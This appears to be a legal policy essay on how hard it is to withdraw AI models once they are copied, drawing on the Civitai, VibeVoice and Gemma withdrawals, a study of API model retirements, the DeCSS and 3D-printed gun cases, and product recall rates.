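In May 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Most of those its users had been making were of female celebrities. The site cited pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It gave uploaders what it called "a short period of time" before deleting at least 50,000 models. Users organised an archive on the chat service Discord and wrote software to move models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later traced more than 5,000 of them there.

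The archivists had given the models names like "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name found nothing. To find a model, users had to know about a separate website that matched each deleted model to its new address. The reporter found the copies because two researchers, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had kept a list of the deleted models and their hashes. Hugging Face could have used the same list to block the uploads, at least until somebody altered the files.

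The 5,000 models are about a tenth of those Civitai deleted, and the share that survived is certainly higher, because people also keep private copies. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) concludes that models released this way can't be fully recalled. But someone who once typed a name into Civitai now has to find the archive first, and some casual users will have given up. The notice period helped the archivists, so when a model poses a serious danger, a court should have the main hosts remove the files before it announces anything.

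Microsoft gave no such warning when it withdrew VibeVoice, a speech generator, in September 2025. It had released the generator, which can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation in several voices, on August 25. On September 5, Microsoft wrote on the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that people had used the generator in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and that the company had removed the code. Someone had backed up the project on GitHub the day before, according to the log of that community copy (2025).

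The uploader of another copy, *VibeVoice 7B* on Hugging Face, defended it by citing Microsoft's MIT licence, which permits redistribution. The uploader also invited any rights holder who disagreed to file a complaint.

The withdrawal was also partial. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still includes a smaller version of the speech generator, which had about 35,000 downloads in a month. One converted copy of the larger version that Microsoft removed, Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-GGUF*, had 1,890. The gap is consistent with most people taking whatever the developer's official page offers, but it is weak evidence, because other copies of the larger version exist and that version needs a more powerful computer.

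Google's withdrawal of Gemma that November was narrower still. After the model invented a false accusation against Senator Marsha Blackburn, Google removed it from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models and the route a member of the public was most likely to use. Developers could still reach it through Google's programming interface, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn (2025) rejected the removal as inadequate, writing that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model. Google took no action against the downloaded copies.

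### When the provider holds every copy

Companies that serve models from their own computers regularly retire them. From the shutdown date, every request to the old model fails, though the company may keep the file. Anthropic, for example, has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models. These retirements are the best evidence of what happens to builders when a model actually becomes unavailable.

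In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for changes that developers made to their software when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model or a related service. Of the changes tied to completed retirements, an estimated 82% came after the shutdown date. The typical change came 39 days after the shutdown. Among the late changes, only 9% came within a week of the shutdown and 55% within three months.

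Not all of these applications were broken in the meantime. Two people read a sample of the late changes and classed 40% as repairs to a live product and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure. Kim also could not see developers who abandoned their software without changing it, or companies that keep their code private.

Some failures after a withdrawal were hard to notice. In one application that identified dog breeds, the code caught the resulting error and returned "Golden Retriever" every time. A shutdown could go unnoticed in a hospital's software in the same way, so a court that orders a shutdown should require builders to check that their products fail visibly.

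The amount of work depended on how a developer had used the model.

| Type of application | Files changed (median) | Lines of code added (median) | Changed after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Lets the model use tools | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Searches documents for the model | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 | 65% |

Fine-tuned applications needed over a hundred times as much new code as the simplest ones. The sample included only 62 fine-tuned applications, and counting lines of code leaves out the cost of retraining, but the pattern supports giving builders of fine-tuned models longer to switch. The last column, which Kim did not adjust for false matches, suggests that developers with more work to do were not much better at starting early.

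Longer notice seems to reduce late changes. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89% of the changes away from its models came late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, an interface for building chatbots, and only about 13% of changes came late. Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by 2.7 cuts the odds of a late change by about three-quarters. But the longest notice in that estimate was for the Assistants API, and leaving it meant rewriting software, which may itself have made developers plan ahead.

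Advance notice of a shutdown may not make users leave sooner if the deadline can move. Google postponed the end of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026, and developers kept leaving at about the same slow rate before and after both dates. Users might leave just as slowly if a judge set a wind-down period and then kept extending it.

These builders also had an easier task than many who lose a model to a court order. Most moved to a newer model from the same company, and only 8% switched providers. If a court banned a developer's whole model family, builders would lose that option.

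### Reposting a leaked secret

Courts faced the problem of files already in circulation long before language models could be downloaded. In October 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, published DeCSS, the program for unlocking encrypted DVDs that was later at issue in *Corley*. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the encryption, said the program contained its trade secrets. Andrew Bunner, who had not helped write it, put a copy on his website. The association sued him and many others who had reposted the program or linked to it.

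In January 2000 a California judge ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS but declined to ban links to it. He worried that if publication always destroyed a trade secret, thieves would have a reason to publish as fast and as widely as possible. A developer about to lose a model could have the same reason to release it quickly and widely.

The case, *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, then went through the state's appeal courts for four years. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held that such an order would not violate free speech if trade secret law justified it. In 2004 a lower appeal court decided that trade secret law had not justified this order, because so many people had the program by the time the association asked for the order that there was probably no secret left to protect. The court added that a brief or obscure posting might not have ended the secrecy. The association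 had already moved to drop the case before this decision.

The order kept DeCSS off the defendants' websites but failed almost completely to deny people the program. Anyone could still find it elsewhere, and protesters printed the code on T-shirts.

The court's reasoning would count against a developer that wanted its leaked weights back as trade secrets, because a secret loses its value to its owner once everyone knows it, and taking down more copies then achieves nothing. The reasoning is less persuasive for a dangerous model. If a model can help someone make a virus, each additional person who obtains it may add to the danger, so keeping it from even some of them has value.

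### Gun designs

The long dispute over 3D-printed guns concerned that kind of danger. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, published files for printing a plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the group to remove them while officials considered whether publication broke arms export rules. The group complied, but people had reportedly downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

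Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the government was suppressing speech. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let it republish its files while the case continued. The judges reasoned that the group would lose only some time if it later won, whereas files released in the meantime would stay online for good even if the government won. That argument would support an early, temporary order against publishing a model's weights, but it is much weaker once the weights are out.

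In 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow publication from August 1. Several states sued to stop it, and on July 31 Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked it. Defense Distributed had put files online a few days earlier, and it argued that some of its designs had been available for years. Lasnik rejected that argument. He wrote that a skilled searcher might find a file in a remote part of the internet, but that this did not make it harmless to post the same file on a well-known website.

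The judge thought it was worth restricting ordinary access to the files even if determined people could still get them. His order rested on export rules, so it did not stop people from sharing the files within the United States, and Wilson began selling them to American customers for delivery by mail. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit threw out a later injunction in the dispute because Congress had barred courts from reviewing that kind of decision. By then the Commerce Department had its own rules against posting many such files online without a licence.

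The litigation never established how many people the orders kept from getting a gun design. It showed that judges will act against a file already in circulation if they think wider access would do harm, but they need a statute that covers the situation.

### How complete ordinary recalls are

Recalls of physical products also leave many items uncorrected, despite regulators and decades of practice. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled products in the preceding years, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. Companies could empty warehouses and shop shelves, but most buyers never responded. Some of those buyers had probably thrown the product away without telling anyone, so the 6% understates how many products went out of use.

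Removing a model from Hugging Face can be quick and nearly complete on that site, but it affects almost none of the copies people have already downloaded.

Vehicle recalls work better. In the mid-2010s, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration put their average completion rate at about 75%. But carmakers can write to owners at their registered addresses and offer a free repair. Nobody registers a downloaded model, and a recall would ask the builder to give up something useful. A free replacement, already tested for the builder's purpose, would probably persuade more of the honest builders to comply, but it would not persuade someone who wanted the model because it was dangerous.
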